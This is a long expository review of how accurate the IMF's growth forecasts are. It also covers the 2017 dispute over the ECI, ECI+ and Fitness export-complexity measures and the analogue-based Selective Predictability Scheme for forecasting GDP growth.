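Researchers usually compare the IMF's growth forecasts with those from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys private forecasters every month. *An Evaluation of the World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Timmermann, 2007) found that the two performed similarly, and later studies found the same, at least for short horizons.

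Whether the IMF's World Economic Outlook (WEO) is more accurate than the Consensus surveys depends on which month's survey the researcher uses. Celasun and colleagues first compared the WEO's spring and autumn forecasts with the March and September surveys. The WEO had the lower RMSE in 56 to 66 percent of countries, except for spring forecasts of the next year, where the share was only about 40 percent. When they used the April and October surveys instead, the few extra weeks of data made Consensus more accurate in most cases. Researchers who give a rival method full-year figures that the IMF did not have give it a larger advantage than those few weeks did.

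In *Data Transparency and GDP Growth Forecast Errors*, World Bank researchers Gatti, Lederman and colleagues found that the World Bank's growth forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic than those of the IMF and the private sector. They also found that the World Bank's January forecasts of growth in the same year were still off by an average of 1.3 percentage points between 2010 and 2020.

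### Two to five years ahead

The IMF's record is worse at longer horizons. The Independent Evaluation Office examined forecasts for three, four and five years ahead in 180 countries from 1990 to 2011. The forecasts overestimated average growth in two-thirds to three-quarters of the countries, and the gap was statistically significant in 20 to 30 percent of them. The average overestimate was 0.14 to 0.76 percentage points a year, depending on the horizon and how the office measured it. The forecasts were clearly more accurate than a "no change" forecast, but somewhat less accurate than those from Consensus Economics.

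de Resende (2014), in *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth*, the background study for that evaluation, judged that the forecasts met basic efficiency standards for about 70 to 80 percent of member countries. Forecasts are efficient if nobody could have predicted their errors from information available at the time. But a country has only about twenty yearly outcomes in this period, and forecasts several years ahead often miss in the same direction for several years in a row. Many countries could pass such a test simply because there was too little data to detect a moderate bias.

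In the more recent data that Celasun and colleagues used, the median overprediction of a single year's growth was about 0.3 percentage points two years ahead and about 0.5 points three to five years ahead. For a quarter of countries, the overprediction at three to five years was more than 1 point. If a country's forecasts were unbiased for the first year and had the median biases after that, the forecast of annualised growth over all five years would be about 0.4 points too high, since $(0 + 0.3 + 3 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.36$.

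An error of that size can affect policy. The Independent Evaluation Office notes that a 1-point change in the growth or inflation forecast can determine whether a government's debt looks sustainable or explosive.

Hellwig notes that IMF forecasts assume any output gap (the difference between actual and potential output) closes within five years. This may explain part of the optimism, because an economy in a slump must then grow unusually fast in the forecast. Celasun and colleagues tested next-year forecasts for advanced economies and found that, in about a third of these economies, the IMF systematically overpredicted growth when it estimated that output was below potential.

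They also compared the WEO with a naive benchmark, each country's average growth up to the forecast date. For each country they divided the WEO's mean squared error by the benchmark's. The ratio, $U$, is above 1 if the benchmark was more accurate.

For forecasts of the current year, $U$ was below about 0.6 in three-quarters of countries, so the IMF was much more accurate than the average. For forecasts three to five years ahead, the median $U$ was slightly below 1, and the average was more accurate than the IMF in close to half of all countries. In advanced economies, the median $U$ reached 1 even for spring forecasts of the next year.

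Forecasts for fuel exporters had the largest errors, with a median RMSE of about 3.7 points at three to five years. But they were among the best relative to the benchmark, because these countries' growth is so volatile that its past average predicts it poorly.

### Forecasts that vary too much

Optimism explains only a small part of the error. If a country's forecasts have an RMSE of 2 points and are 0.5 points too high on average, removing the bias lowers the RMSE only to $\sqrt{4 - 0.25} = 1.94$. Hellwig tested whether the forecasts also differ too much from one another.

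Hellwig applied the Copas regression of outcomes on forecasts to the WEO forecasts made since 1990, separately for each horizon and group of countries. A slope below 1 in this regression is a sign of overfitting. For low-income countries, forecasts of growth five years ahead needed to shrink almost halfway toward average growth. For example, if average growth is 4 percent and the IMF forecasts 8 percent, the best guess is only a little above 6 percent. Forecasts of single-year growth in advanced economies showed no systematic need for shrinking, but forecasts of their cumulative growth over five years did.

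Hellwig attributes this to overfitting, as in the small-sample simulation. Advanced economies have longer and steadier records, and the IMF's economists can also consult model-based forecasts and forecasts from many other institutions.

A slope of one half has a striking consequence. Let $V$ be the variance of the forecasts, $\beta$ the slope, $b$ the average overprediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance that the forecasts can't explain. If a benchmark uses the correct average growth rate for every country, the expected squared errors are:

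$$\text{MSE}_{\text{IMF}} = \sigma^2 + (1-\beta)^2 V + b^2, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{average}} = \sigma^2 + \beta^2 V$$

If $b$ is zero and the slope is one half, these are equal. The forecasts then contain information, but they overstate it so much that they are no more accurate than a constant.

The comparison is close, as a rough calculation shows. Hellwig reports that annual growth has a standard deviation of 4.3 points across countries and years, and that the standard deviation of the five-year-ahead forecasts is a little less than half that, or about 2 points. The table combines these figures with a slope of 0.52 and an average overprediction of 0.5 points.

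| Forecast of growth in the fifth year | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Average growth for every country | 4.30 |
| IMF-style forecast | 4.31 |
| IMF-style forecast, corrected for slope and optimism | 4.17 |

Even the corrected forecast is only 3 percent more accurate than the average, because most of the variation in growth that far ahead can't be predicted from the forecast.

Hellwig also compared the WEO directly with a constant. Each year's benchmark forecast for every country was the average growth rate of all countries from 1970 to the previous year. The WEO forecasts, which country specialists prepare, were much more accurate for the current year, but their advantage shrank as the horizon grew. Five years ahead, the global average had a slightly lower squared error than the WEO, but the difference was not significant in a Diebold-Mariano test with standard errors clustered by year. This does not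 prove that the two are equally good, because about twenty overlapping years are too few to distinguish similar forecasts.

When Hellwig used a slope estimated only from earlier data to decide how much to shrink each year's forecasts, their accuracy improved on average, mostly because of low-income countries. Accuracy became slightly worse for advanced and emerging economies, probably because the best amount of shrinking had changed over time.

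A third comparison used LASSO, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets the weakest to zero. Hellwig gave it eight predictors, including income per person, recent growth, population growth and the real exchange rate (a measure of a country's prices relative to other countries'). The model used the WEO's own April data where possible, and only outcomes that had already occurred. It had a lower squared error than the WEO at all but the shortest horizons, and the difference was significant at five years. Low-income countries accounted for the gain.

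Hellwig's LASSO test is a backtest, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of predictors. But the model was probably more accurate than the IMF mainly because its forecasts varied much less, which doesn't require hindsight. Their standard deviation was just over a quarter that of actual growth.

Hellwig fitted LASSO models to both the WEO forecasts and actual growth, then compared the coefficients to find out what the IMF's economists overreact to. The forecasts gave too much weight to the previous year's growth and to population growth, and too little to the real exchange rate.

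### The pandemic and after

During the pandemic, the IMF's forecasts erred in the other direction. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the growth forecasts of June 2020 were much too pessimistic. Consensus forecasts were also too pessimistic, but by less. The office thought that staff had tried to reflect the information they had at the time. It considered the failure to predict the 2021 surge in inflation a bigger miss.

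Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, used 103 sets of forecasts published between May 1990 and January 2024, covering 188 countries and 13 variables. They tested whether changes in a forecast predict its later error:

$$y_{t+h} - F_t = \alpha + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{error}$$

$F_t$ is the current forecast and $F_{t-1}$ is the previous forecast for the same year. If forecasters use new information correctly, $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is −0.2, then after forecasters raise a forecast by 1 point, growth tends to be 0.2 points below the new forecast, which means they overreacted.

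Aktuğ and Rezghi found that the IMF's forecasts overreacted to news for most variables. The overreaction was stronger for good news than for bad, and at longer horizons. It was weaker during downturns and in countries with an IMF programme, and they suggest this is because forecasters pay more attention when mistakes matter more. The overreaction fits Hellwig's finding that the forecasts vary too much, and helps explain their optimism. But the results combine more than thirty years, so they don't show whether the IMF has improved since the pandemic.

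Sholomytskyi (2026), in *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts*, studied 29 economies from 1999 to 2023 and confirmed that growth forecasts were optimistic. Growth rates in different countries also moved together less in the forecasts than in reality. The forecasts gave too little weight to growth in the United States and China, and this did not improve over the period. However, Celasun and colleagues had found that in almost a third of countries, the IMF tended to overpredict growth when its five-year-ahead forecast for China was high.

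Some of the IMF's most recent errors were underpredictions. ISO 500's *Global economic weakness persisted in 2024* reports that in April 2025 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 2.8 percent that year. A year later, the IMF estimated growth at about 3.4 percent in 2024–25. Its five-year forecasts will take much longer to judge. The IMF published its first forecasts for 2026 in 2021, and nobody can score them until 2027.

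### What country knowledge adds

For advanced and emerging economies, the IMF's forecasts did contain information that the LASSO model's other predictors lacked. When Hellwig added the WEO forecast to the predictors, the model nearly always selected it for these economies, though with a reduced weight. For low-income countries, the weight fell almost to zero at horizons beyond one year.

The Independent Evaluation Office compared short-term forecast errors from 2007 to 2011 with the careers of the economists who made the forecasts, and found that more experienced staff made smaller errors. Experience with the particular country mattered for low-income countries but had little relation to accuracy elsewhere. The office attributes this to low-income countries having less data and few other forecasters, so desk economists have to rely more on judgement. It also found that the IMF often lost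 this knowledge when staff changed posts, because there was no standard way to hand it over. Only half of the desk economists surveyed said that anyone had analysed past forecast errors during their time on the desk.

An IMF forecast also comes with an economic explanation, which a LASSO forecast lacks. Hellwig acknowledges that decision makers often need an explanation, and that providing one may reduce accuracy somewhat.

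### Why the IMF is a low bar at five years

The IMF's current-year forecasts are far better than an average, so a new method that beats them has shown some skill. Five years ahead, a researcher could match the IMF by forecasting the same growth rate for every country. Comparing a method only with the IMF at that horizon therefore can't show whether it can tell fast-growing countries from slow-growing ones.

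A researcher should also report the error of both naive averages. The country's own average is a strong benchmark for advanced economies, whose growth is fairly steady, and it was as accurate as the IMF there even at short horizons. The global average is a stronger benchmark where a country's past growth is erratic or its record is short. A method that beats only the WEO may do so just by making cautious forecasts, but one that also beats both averages, on the same countries and with the same information, captures something the IMF missed.

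## Why did tests of economic complexity measures disagree?

To beat both the IMF and the naive averages at five years, a forecaster needs information missing from both. Some researchers look for it in exports. A country that exports aircraft engines must have engineers, reliable electricity and specialised suppliers, so its exports are indirect evidence of what its economy can do. César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann published a score based on this idea, the Economic Complexity Index (ECI), in 2009, and the Rome group published another, Economic Fitness, in 2012. In 2017, Hidalgo's group and the Rome group argued publicly about which score predicts growth better.

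### How exports become a score

Both scores start from a table with a row for each country and a column for each product. Let $X_{cp}$ be the dollar value of country $c$'s exports of product $p$. Large countries export more of almost everything, so researchers compare a product's share of the country's exports with its share of world trade. Economists call the ratio revealed comparative advantage (RCA):

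$$RCA_{cp} = \frac{X_{cp}/X_c}{X_p/X}$$

Here $X_c$ is the country's total exports, $X_p$ is world exports of the product, and $X$ is all world exports. If shoes make up 3 percent of a country's exports and 1 percent of world trade, the ratio is 3. The researcher sets $M_{cp}$ to 1 if the ratio is at least 1, and to 0 otherwise. The sum of a country's row is its diversity $k_c$, the number of products it exports competitively. The sum of a product's column is its ubiquity $k_p$, the number of countries that export it competitively.

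The ECI of a country is the average complexity of its products, and the complexity of a product (PCI) is the average ECI of the countries that export it. Up to a constant factor:

$$ECI_c = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_p M_{cp}\,PCI_p, \qquad PCI_p = \frac{1}{k_p}\sum_c M_{cp}\,ECI_c$$

The definition is circular, but the equations can be solved. Substituting one into the other makes each country's score an average of all countries' scores, with more weight on those with similar exports. Giving every country the same score is always a solution, but it doesn't rank them. The ECI is the next solution (the second eigenvector), rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

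Fitness replaces the first average with a sum and the second with a formula that the weakest exporters dominate:

$$F_c = \sum_p M_{cp}\,Q_p, \qquad Q_p = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}/F_c}$$

$Q_p$ is the complexity of product $p$. The researcher starts with every score at 1, calculates new scores from the old ones, divides the new scores by their mean, and repeats until they settle.

Suppose two countries export crude oil, one with a score of 4 and the other with 0.1. Averaging the scores gives oil a complexity of 2.05, mostly because of the strong exporter. The Fitness formula gives $1/(1/4 + 1/0.1)$, or about 0.1, on the reasoning that a product a weak economy can export is probably not hard to make.

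Whether a measure sums or averages product complexities matters just as much. Pietronero and colleagues imagine that country A exports ten products with complexities from 1 to 10, while country B exports a single product with a complexity of 6. The averages are 5.5 for A and 6 for B, so the ECI ranks B higher, although A also exports B's only product and four more complex ones. Summing the complexities instead gives A 55 and B 6.

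In 2019, Pietronero and colleagues applied the same reasoning to China. If China closed every industry except coalfish, a product of slightly above-average complexity, its ECI rank would rise from 40th to 4th and its Fitness rank would fall from 1st to 169th. This shows that the ECI is no guide to industrial policy, but it is weaker evidence about forecasting, because no real country does this. Pietronero and colleagues accept that, in real data, countries with more products also tend to have more complex ones, which is why many ECI rankings look reasonable.

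### ECI+ and its growth regressions

In July 2017, Albeaik, Kaltenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the Economic Complexity Index*, proposed a replacement called ECI+. Hidalgo was one of the researchers. ECI+ uses dollar values, so it needs no cut-off at an RCA of 1. It takes a country's total exports and gives more weight to products that are hard to export. In 2015, for example, three countries accounted for 86 percent of the world's exports of large aircraft, whereas many countries exported men's trousers. The formula is again circular:

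$$X_c^{N} = \sum_p \frac{X_{cp}}{\sum_{c'} X_{c'p}/X_{c'}^{N-1}}$$

$X_c^N$ is country $c$'s corrected export total after $N$ rounds. ECI+ is the logarithm of its final value, minus a term for the size of the country's export economy.

Albeaik and colleagues then regressed growth from 1973 to 2013 on each measure in turn, along with starting income, the measure multiplied by starting income, education, capital per worker and population. The table shows the adjusted R², the share of the variation in growth that the regression explains, less a small penalty for each variable. The fixed-effects versions give each country its own average growth rate, so the measure can only explain changes within a country over time.

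| Regression | ECI+ | ECI | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year growth | 0.242 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| 10-year growth | 0.296 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| 20-year growth | 0.416 | 0.394 | 0.328 |
| 40-year growth | 0.485 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| 5-year growth, fixed effects | 0.288 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| 10-year growth, fixed effects | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.433 |
| 20-year growth, fixed effects | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.636 |

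They concluded that ECI+ was the best measure available. Without fixed effects, the measures ranked in the same order at every horizon. With fixed effects, each measure ranked first at one horizon, although the coefficients on Fitness were never statistically significant. The gaps are also smaller than they look. For five-year growth without fixed effects, the typical error was 2.62 percentage points with ECI+ and 2.67 with Fitness.

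### One formula with two names

Within weeks, Gabrielli, Cristelli and colleagues (2017), in *Why we like the ECI+ algorithm*, showed that the new formula was the Fitness formula. Substituting the equation for $Q_p$ into the one for $F_c$, and using dollar exports $X_{cp}$ in place of $M_{cp}$, gives:

$$F_c = \sum_p \frac{X_{cp}}{\sum_{c'} X_{c'p}/F_{c'}}$$

This is the ECI+ equation with $F$ written for $X$. The Rome group had already discussed using dollar values in 2013.

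The two scores still differ in practice, because Fitness normally uses the table of ones and zeros and ECI+ also subtracts the size term. The subtraction matters because Gabrielli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the size term and the score before subtraction. The Rome group later mocked a test in which the same algorithm works well under the name ECI+ and badly under the name Fitness. Their criticism is unfair as it stands, because a formula can give good forecasts with one set of inputs and bad ones with another.

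Their other, more serious objection concerns Albeaik and colleagues' report that Fitness ranked Greece above Japan, Sweden and China. The Rome group's published ranking for 2010 had China 2nd, Japan 4th, Sweden 14th and Greece 34th. Gabrielli and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and could reproduce the odd ranking only by running the Fitness calculation for one round, from unusual starting values. After 200 rounds, the ranking looked like the published one and agreed much better with ECI+.

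A single round from the usual starting values would be no better, because every product would still have a complexity of 1 and Fitness would just count products. If the diagnosis is right, the Fitness columns in the table above don't measure Fitness. The diagnosis is an inference from matching graphs, but Hidalgo's group did not dispute it in their reply.

### The 729 variants

The reply came the same month. Albeaik, Kaltenberg and colleagues (2017), in *729 new measures of economic complexity*, acknowledged the equivalence and called it an oversight. They then asked how easy it is to find a variant of the ECI that works, using a general formula with six exponents:

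$$K_c = \frac{1}{k_c^{\varepsilon}}\Big(\sum_p M_{cp}\,K_p^{\alpha}\Big)^{\gamma}, \qquad K_p = \frac{1}{k_p^{\theta}}\Big(\sum_c M_{cp}\,K_c^{\beta}\Big)^{\delta}$$

$K_c$ and $K_p$ are the scores of countries and products, and $k_c$ and $k_p$ are diversity and ubiquity. In the ECI, all six exponents equal 1. In Fitness, $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, $\beta = \delta = -1$ and $\varepsilon = \theta = 0$. Allowing each exponent to be 1, 0 or −1 gives 729 variants. Albeaik and colleagues put each variant into regressions of ten-year growth that also included starting income and population.

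They found that 29 percent of the variants had an R² within 90 percent of the best one's. They also ran 15 regressions for each variant, with different starting years, and counted how many gave a positive coefficient significant at the 1 percent level. The highest count was 9, which 32 of the 729 variants reached, including the ECI but not Fitness. Random numbers never reached 9. Elsewhere the paper mentions 59 variants that were significant in all 15 regressions, which can't be right if the highest count was 9.

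Many of the 729 variants are equivalent. If $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ is zero, the product scores drop out and $K_c$ is just a power of the number of products a country exports. This happens in 405 variants, and in 135 of those the power is zero, so every country gets the same score. Each of the other 324 variants gives the same country scores as another, because replacing $K_p$ with $1/K_p$ only reverses the signs of $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $\theta$. So at most 162 different formulas depend on which products a country exports, and the 32 successful variants are probably 16 measures counted twice. Albeaik and colleagues knew that some variants were equivalent but thought this did not affect their general point.

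It does affect the 29 percent, which depends on how many duplicates and empty formulas are in the list. The 90 percent rule is also lenient. For growth from 1998 to 2008, almost all variants had an R² between 16 and 18 percent, so nearly all came within 90 percent of the best. According to a footnote, starting income accounted for most of the R² in that period. A variant that gave every country the same score would therefore have come close to passing.

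### Two readings of the same result

Hidalgo's group concluded that the link between exports and growth is robust, because so many formulas detect it. They called further attempts to improve the formula futile, including their own from a few weeks earlier, and said researchers should instead study how countries acquire and spread knowledge.

The Rome group drew the opposite lesson from the similar scores. Pietronero and colleagues argued that a test is bad if it cannot distinguish measures that rank countries very differently. They compared it to judging theories of gravity by whether a stone thrown out of a window falls. A hundred theories would pass without being equally good. The group's main example was the ranking of China and Qatar, an oil exporter with few other products.

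| Ranking | Year | China | Oil exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, from the Rome group | 2015 | 1st | Qatar, 118th |
| ECI, recalculated by the Rome group | 2015 | 42nd | Qatar, 31st |
| ECI, MIT website as archived in April 2017 | 2015 | 38th | Qatar, 28th |
| ECI, MIT website in February 2019 | 2016 | 33rd | Saudi Arabia, 29th |
| ECI, Harvard website in February 2019 | 2016 | 18th | Saudi Arabia, 50th |

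ECI rankings also differ, even between the two websites of the ECI's creators. Pietronero and colleagues reported that the MIT site changed its rankings after 9 July 2017, dropping 20 countries without explanation. The new list still placed Slovakia 16th, above China. Researchers testing the ECI therefore have to specify which data and list of countries they use.

Two measures can disagree widely about a few countries and still give similar regression results. In a list of 150 countries, moving China by 41 places and Qatar by 87 would lower the rank correlation between the measures only from 1 to about 0.98. A growth regression also counts China as one observation, the same as Qatar.

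The Rome group is right that the 2017 regressions could barely separate the measures. Among the 729 variants, the four that Hidalgo's group singled out as typical of the most successful ones multiply a product's score by the number of countries that export it. This reverses the usual assumption that complex products have few exporters, yet the four variants' R² was within 1 percentage point of the ECI's. Because the regressions rated a measure and something close to its opposite almost equally, they provide little evidence about why either works.

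But the Rome group's alternative, checking whether a ranking looks realistic, is not a strict test either. *Economic Fitness* ranks China first, which looks realistic to anyone who knows how fast China has grown, but growth is the outcome that the measure is supposed to predict. *Quantifying China's Regional Economic Complexity* (2017) similarly points out that it is hard to say which of the two scores ranks Chinese provinces best, because nobody knows the true ranking.

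### What each score captures

Later comparisons suggest that the ECI and Fitness are closely related but emphasise different things. *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo, 2022) cites correlations between them of 0.86 and 0.87 in trade data. Fitness has a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of products a country exports, while the ECI depends more on which products they are. Small, rich economies such as Finland and Singapore therefore do well on the ECI, and China and India do well on Fitness.

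McNerney, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the short-term and long-term dynamics of economic structural change*, found the same split among many proposed measures, which they calculated from 2016 trade data. Nearly all fell into one of two families. One, which includes Fitness, follows a country's diversity, and the other, which includes the ECI, follows the composition of its exports. Both families emerged from a simple model in which countries move into products related to those they already make. McNerney and colleagues therefore consider the two families complementary, and they doubt that either necessarily measures complexity. If they are right, testing whether the two together forecast better than either alone is more useful than testing one against the other.

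Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, gave the ECI a theoretical basis. In their simplest model, economy $c$ has some productive capability with probability $r_c$, and product $p$ requires it with probability $q_p$. Output is proportional to $1 - q_p(1 - r_c)$, the probability that the economy does not lack something the product needs. Working out the RCA shows that an economy exports a product competitively only if:

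$$(r_c - \langle r\rangle)(q_p - \langle q\rangle) \ge 0$$

The angle brackets denote averages, so economies with above-average capability specialise in demanding products, those below average specialise in easy ones, and an economy exactly at the average specialises in everything. The table applies this rule to five economies and six products. The ECI values come from the paper, and the Fitness values follow from the formula above.

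| Economies | Products exported | ECI | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with high capability | The 3 demanding ones | 1 | 0.83 |
| One with average capability | All 6 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Two with low capability | The 3 easy ones | −1 | 0.83 |

The ECI puts the economies in the right order. Fitness gives the average economy twice the score of the others and doesn't separate the high group from the low one. But the export table doesn't show which group is the capable one, so even with the ECI the researcher has to decide which end of the scale is high.

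The example also depends on the shape of the export table. The Rome group designed Fitness for tables that look like a staircase, in which strong economies export nearly everything and weak ones export only what everybody else does. Hidalgo and Stojkoski show that in a perfect staircase, the number of products a country exports (its diversity) rises with its capability, and the ECI still ranks countries correctly. They argue that real data are not perfect staircases because the ECI predicts growth better than diversity does. That evidence comes from growth regressions, so the theory can't settle the dispute about those regressions.

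They also do not claim that the ECI is the only valid measure. They define a good measure as any that always rises with capability. They compared the ECI with three alternatives, which did not include Fitness. When they added differences in country size and 30 percent random noise, only the ECI and a version based on logarithms of the RCA still recovered the capabilities.

The inputs may matter as much as the formula. In *Economic complexity at subnational level*, Du and Zaccaria (2026), the latter a member of the Rome group, compared complexity scores for products, which should be the same wherever they are measured. With world trade data, the ECI and Fitness product scores were correlated with each other and with an older index based on exporters' incomes. When the same formulas were applied to regions within Brazil, China and Italy, the resulting product scores had no correlation with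 the worldwide ones. Du and Zaccaria conclude that researchers should take product scores from world trade data and use them to score regions.

### What a regression with starting income can show

Growth regressions include starting income because poorer countries can often grow faster by catching up. The coefficient on the ECI then shows whether countries with more complex exports later grew faster than others with the same starting income. In Hidalgo's example, Peru had twice South Korea's income per person in 1973, but its ECI was −0.8 and South Korea's was 0.86. South Korea was predicted to grow faster because its exports were complex for its income.

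The evidence for this is reasonably good. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) reports a regression of ten-year growth over 1999–2009 and 2009–2019. Adding the ECI to starting income raised the R² from 0.09 to 0.23, which reduces the typical in-sample error by about 8 percent.

Differences between the measures are much smaller. Hidalgo cites one comparison in which the ECI regression explained 33.4 percent of the variation in growth and the Fitness regression 29.7 percent, and another in which they explained 12 and 9 percent. The ECI regression's typical error was therefore only about 2 to 3 percent smaller. The comparisons suggest that the ECI's advantage in linear regressions isn't solely due to the alleged mistake of 2017. Mariani, Vidmer and colleagues (2015) ran a different kind of test in *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products*. They tested how well the methods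 rank countries and products by their importance in the trade network, and Fitness outperformed the method behind the ECI.

A linear regression can also disadvantage a measure because of its scale. Fitness values of 0.1, 1 and 10 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but on the raw scale the gap between 1 and 10 is ten times the gap between 0.1 and 1. The Rome group normally uses the logarithm of Fitness. Gabrielli and colleagues found that Hidalgo's group had taken the logarithm of ECI+ but not of Fitness.

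All of these regressions measure in-sample fit, so they use information that a forecaster would not have had. The fixed effects, for example, reflect each country's average growth over 1973–2013, which includes growth that a forecaster in 1983 could not have seen. The sample also depends on later information, because Albeaik and colleagues kept only countries that in 2008 had more than 1.25 million people and over 1 billion dollars of exports. A country that had collapsed by then could be missing from the earlier years too.

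Counting significant results doesn't solve this. The 15 regressions use ten-year windows starting in different years between 1985 and 2000, and windows that start a year apart share nine years. Only two windows can fit in the whole period without overlapping, so 9 significant results out of 15 are much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations. Choosing the best of 729 variants on these same years also introduces selection bias, which White's reality check was designed to account for.

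### How to run the comparison out of sample

An out-of-sample test could use the same regression. To forecast growth from 2005 to 2015, a researcher would calculate each country's ECI, ECI+ and Fitness from trade records as they stood in 2005, with the number of rounds and the use of logarithms fixed in advance. The researcher would then estimate one regression per measure on ten-year periods that had ended by 2005, the latest of which began in 1995. Each regression would forecast growth for the same list of countries, chosen with information available in 2005.

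The benchmark should be the same regression without any complexity measure. Comparing errors with this benchmark shows how much export data improve the forecast beyond starting income, which the R² of the full regression does not show. The researcher could also add a regression with both the ECI and Fitness to test whether they are complementary. To include the 729 variants, the researcher would have to choose the best one using only outcomes known by 2005, then score only that one.

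Such a test could probably show whether export data help at all, but it might not rank the measures. With data up to 2025, ten-year forecasts starting in each year from 2005 to 2015 give eleven sets of forecasts but only two periods that don't overlap. An error difference of 2 or 3 percent between the ECI and Fitness would therefore be very hard to distinguish from luck. Five-year forecasts would give four separate periods, which is still few.

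In 2017, Albeaik and colleagues published real forecasts, using their 20-year regressions to predict each country's growth from 2013 to 2033 with all three measures. The forecasts from all three showed continued growth in China, India, the Philippines and much of Eastern Europe, but the ECI+ forecasts were higher for Peru, Mexico and Mongolia and lower for East Africa. The first four years had already passed when the forecasts were published, and nobody can score the full period until 2034. The Fitness forecasts also rely on scores that the Rome group disputes, and recalculating those scores now would turn that part of the comparison into a backtest.

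## Can a simple method beat the IMF's five-year forecasts?

The regressions in the dispute over complexity measures describe past growth and do not forecast it. The Rome group also has a forecasting method, the Selective Predictability Scheme (SPS), which in its usual form needs only each country's Fitness and GDP per capita. In backtests published in 2017, 2018 and 2022, its errors were between 1 percent and a third lower than the IMF's. A 2024 test suggests that Fitness contributed little to the five-year forecasts.

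### Finding countries that were once in the same position

A weather forecaster who doesn't know the equations of the atmosphere can still look for past days that resembled today and see what followed. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied this method of analogues in 1969, and the SPS applies it to countries. To forecast Vietnam's growth from 2010 to 2015, for example, a researcher would:

1. Place every country in every past year on a plane, with the logarithm of Fitness on one axis and the logarithm of GDP per capita on the other.
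2. Find Vietnam's position in 2010.
3. Collect the past cases near that point. Each case, or analogue, is one country in one year.
4. Look up each analogue's growth over the following five years, leaving out any five-year period that had not ended by 2010.
5. Average those growth rates.

The original version uses a grid to decide which cases are near. *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides the plane into 10 by 10 boxes and averages all the five-year moves that started in the same box, provided there are at least three. Countries in the same box get the same forecast. The paper uses a patent index in place of Fitness, and Egypt, Tunisia, Samoa and Senegal have the same forecast as one another in each of the three test windows. For 2010–2015 the forecast was 1.2 percent a year, and actual growth ranged from zero in Samoa to 1.6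 percent in Senegal.

The method is "selective" because it also indicates where its forecasts can be trusted. If $N$ countries start in a box and occupy $n$ different boxes ten years later, the dispersion is $(n-1)/(N-1)$. Six countries that all end up in one box have a dispersion of 0, and three that end up in two boxes have a dispersion of 0.5. The Rome group calls regions with low dispersion laminar and regions with high dispersion chaotic, terms taken from the physics of fluids. On the Fitness plane, the laminar region consists mostly of countries with high Fitness.

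A smooth average flow doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Complexity of products*, Angelini and Di Matteo (2018) applied the SPS to products instead of countries, using each product's complexity and the average income of its exporters. The average movement looked smooth, but individual products moved in every direction, often quickly. Angelini and Di Matteo compared forecasting a product to predicting the path of one molecule in a drifting gas. The SPS beat a forecast that picked a past move at random, but for complexity its error was larger than that of a forecast of no change.

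### The weighted version

In the grid version, a past case just across the edge of a box counts for nothing, while one in the far corner of the same box counts in full. The newer version uses all past cases and gives the closer ones more weight. If case $i$ lies at distance $d_i$ from the country and grew at rate $g_i$ over the following period, the forecast is:

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

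The weights follow a bell curve, or Gaussian kernel, and $\sigma$ sets its width. The logarithms are to base 10, so a country with the same Fitness and twice the income is at a distance of 0.30. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.3 and there are three past cases:

| Past case | Distance | Weight | Growth over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.95 | 4% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.61 | 2% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.14 | −1% |

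The forecast is 2.9 percent, against a simple average of 1.7 percent, because the closest case grew fastest.

The Rome group originally computed this average by random drawing. A computer drew 100 past cases with probabilities proportional to the weights, averaged their growth, and repeated this 1,000 times. The forecast was the mean of the 1,000 averages. Angelini and Di Matteo proved that with more repetitions the forecast approaches the weighted average above, which statisticians have known since 1964 as Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression. So the SPS is a local average, whether or not economies move like a fluid.

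The Gaussian printed in *Forecasting the countries' gross domestic product growth* (Angelini, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2024) and in Angelini and Di Matteo lacks the minus sign. Without it, distant cases would count most. Case C would have a weight of 7.4 against 1.1 for case A, and the forecast would fall to zero. The omission must be a misprint, since the 2018 paper also gives the kernel as $e^{-x^2}$ and explains that the method draws closer cases more often.

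The bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall, is also ambiguous in a way that could affect the results. Angelini and colleagues set it to 0.3 and define it as "1/2σ²", but 0.3 could also be $\sigma$ itself, or the $h$ in $e^{-(d/h)^2}$, the form used in the 2018 paper. The table shows the weight of a past case with the same Fitness but a higher income, relative to an exact match.

| Meaning of 0.3 | Implied σ | Twice as rich | Ten times as rich |
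|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.3$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| $h = 0.3$ | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.00001 |
| $1/(2\sigma^2) = 0.3$ | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Under the definition as printed, a country ten times as rich would count almost three-quarters as much as an exact match. Income would then hardly matter, and the forecasts would be close to an average over most of the world. The other two meanings give a local forecast. The researchers have published their code, which should show which meaning they used.

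### Mixing in recent growth

Growth rates persist to some extent, so a third version of the method averages the SPS forecast with the country's own growth over the previous period. Each is divided by a standard deviation, so that the less certain one counts for less:

$$\hat g_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\hat g/\sigma_{S} + g_{\text{past}}/\sigma_{P}}{1/\sigma_{S} + 1/\sigma_{P}}$$

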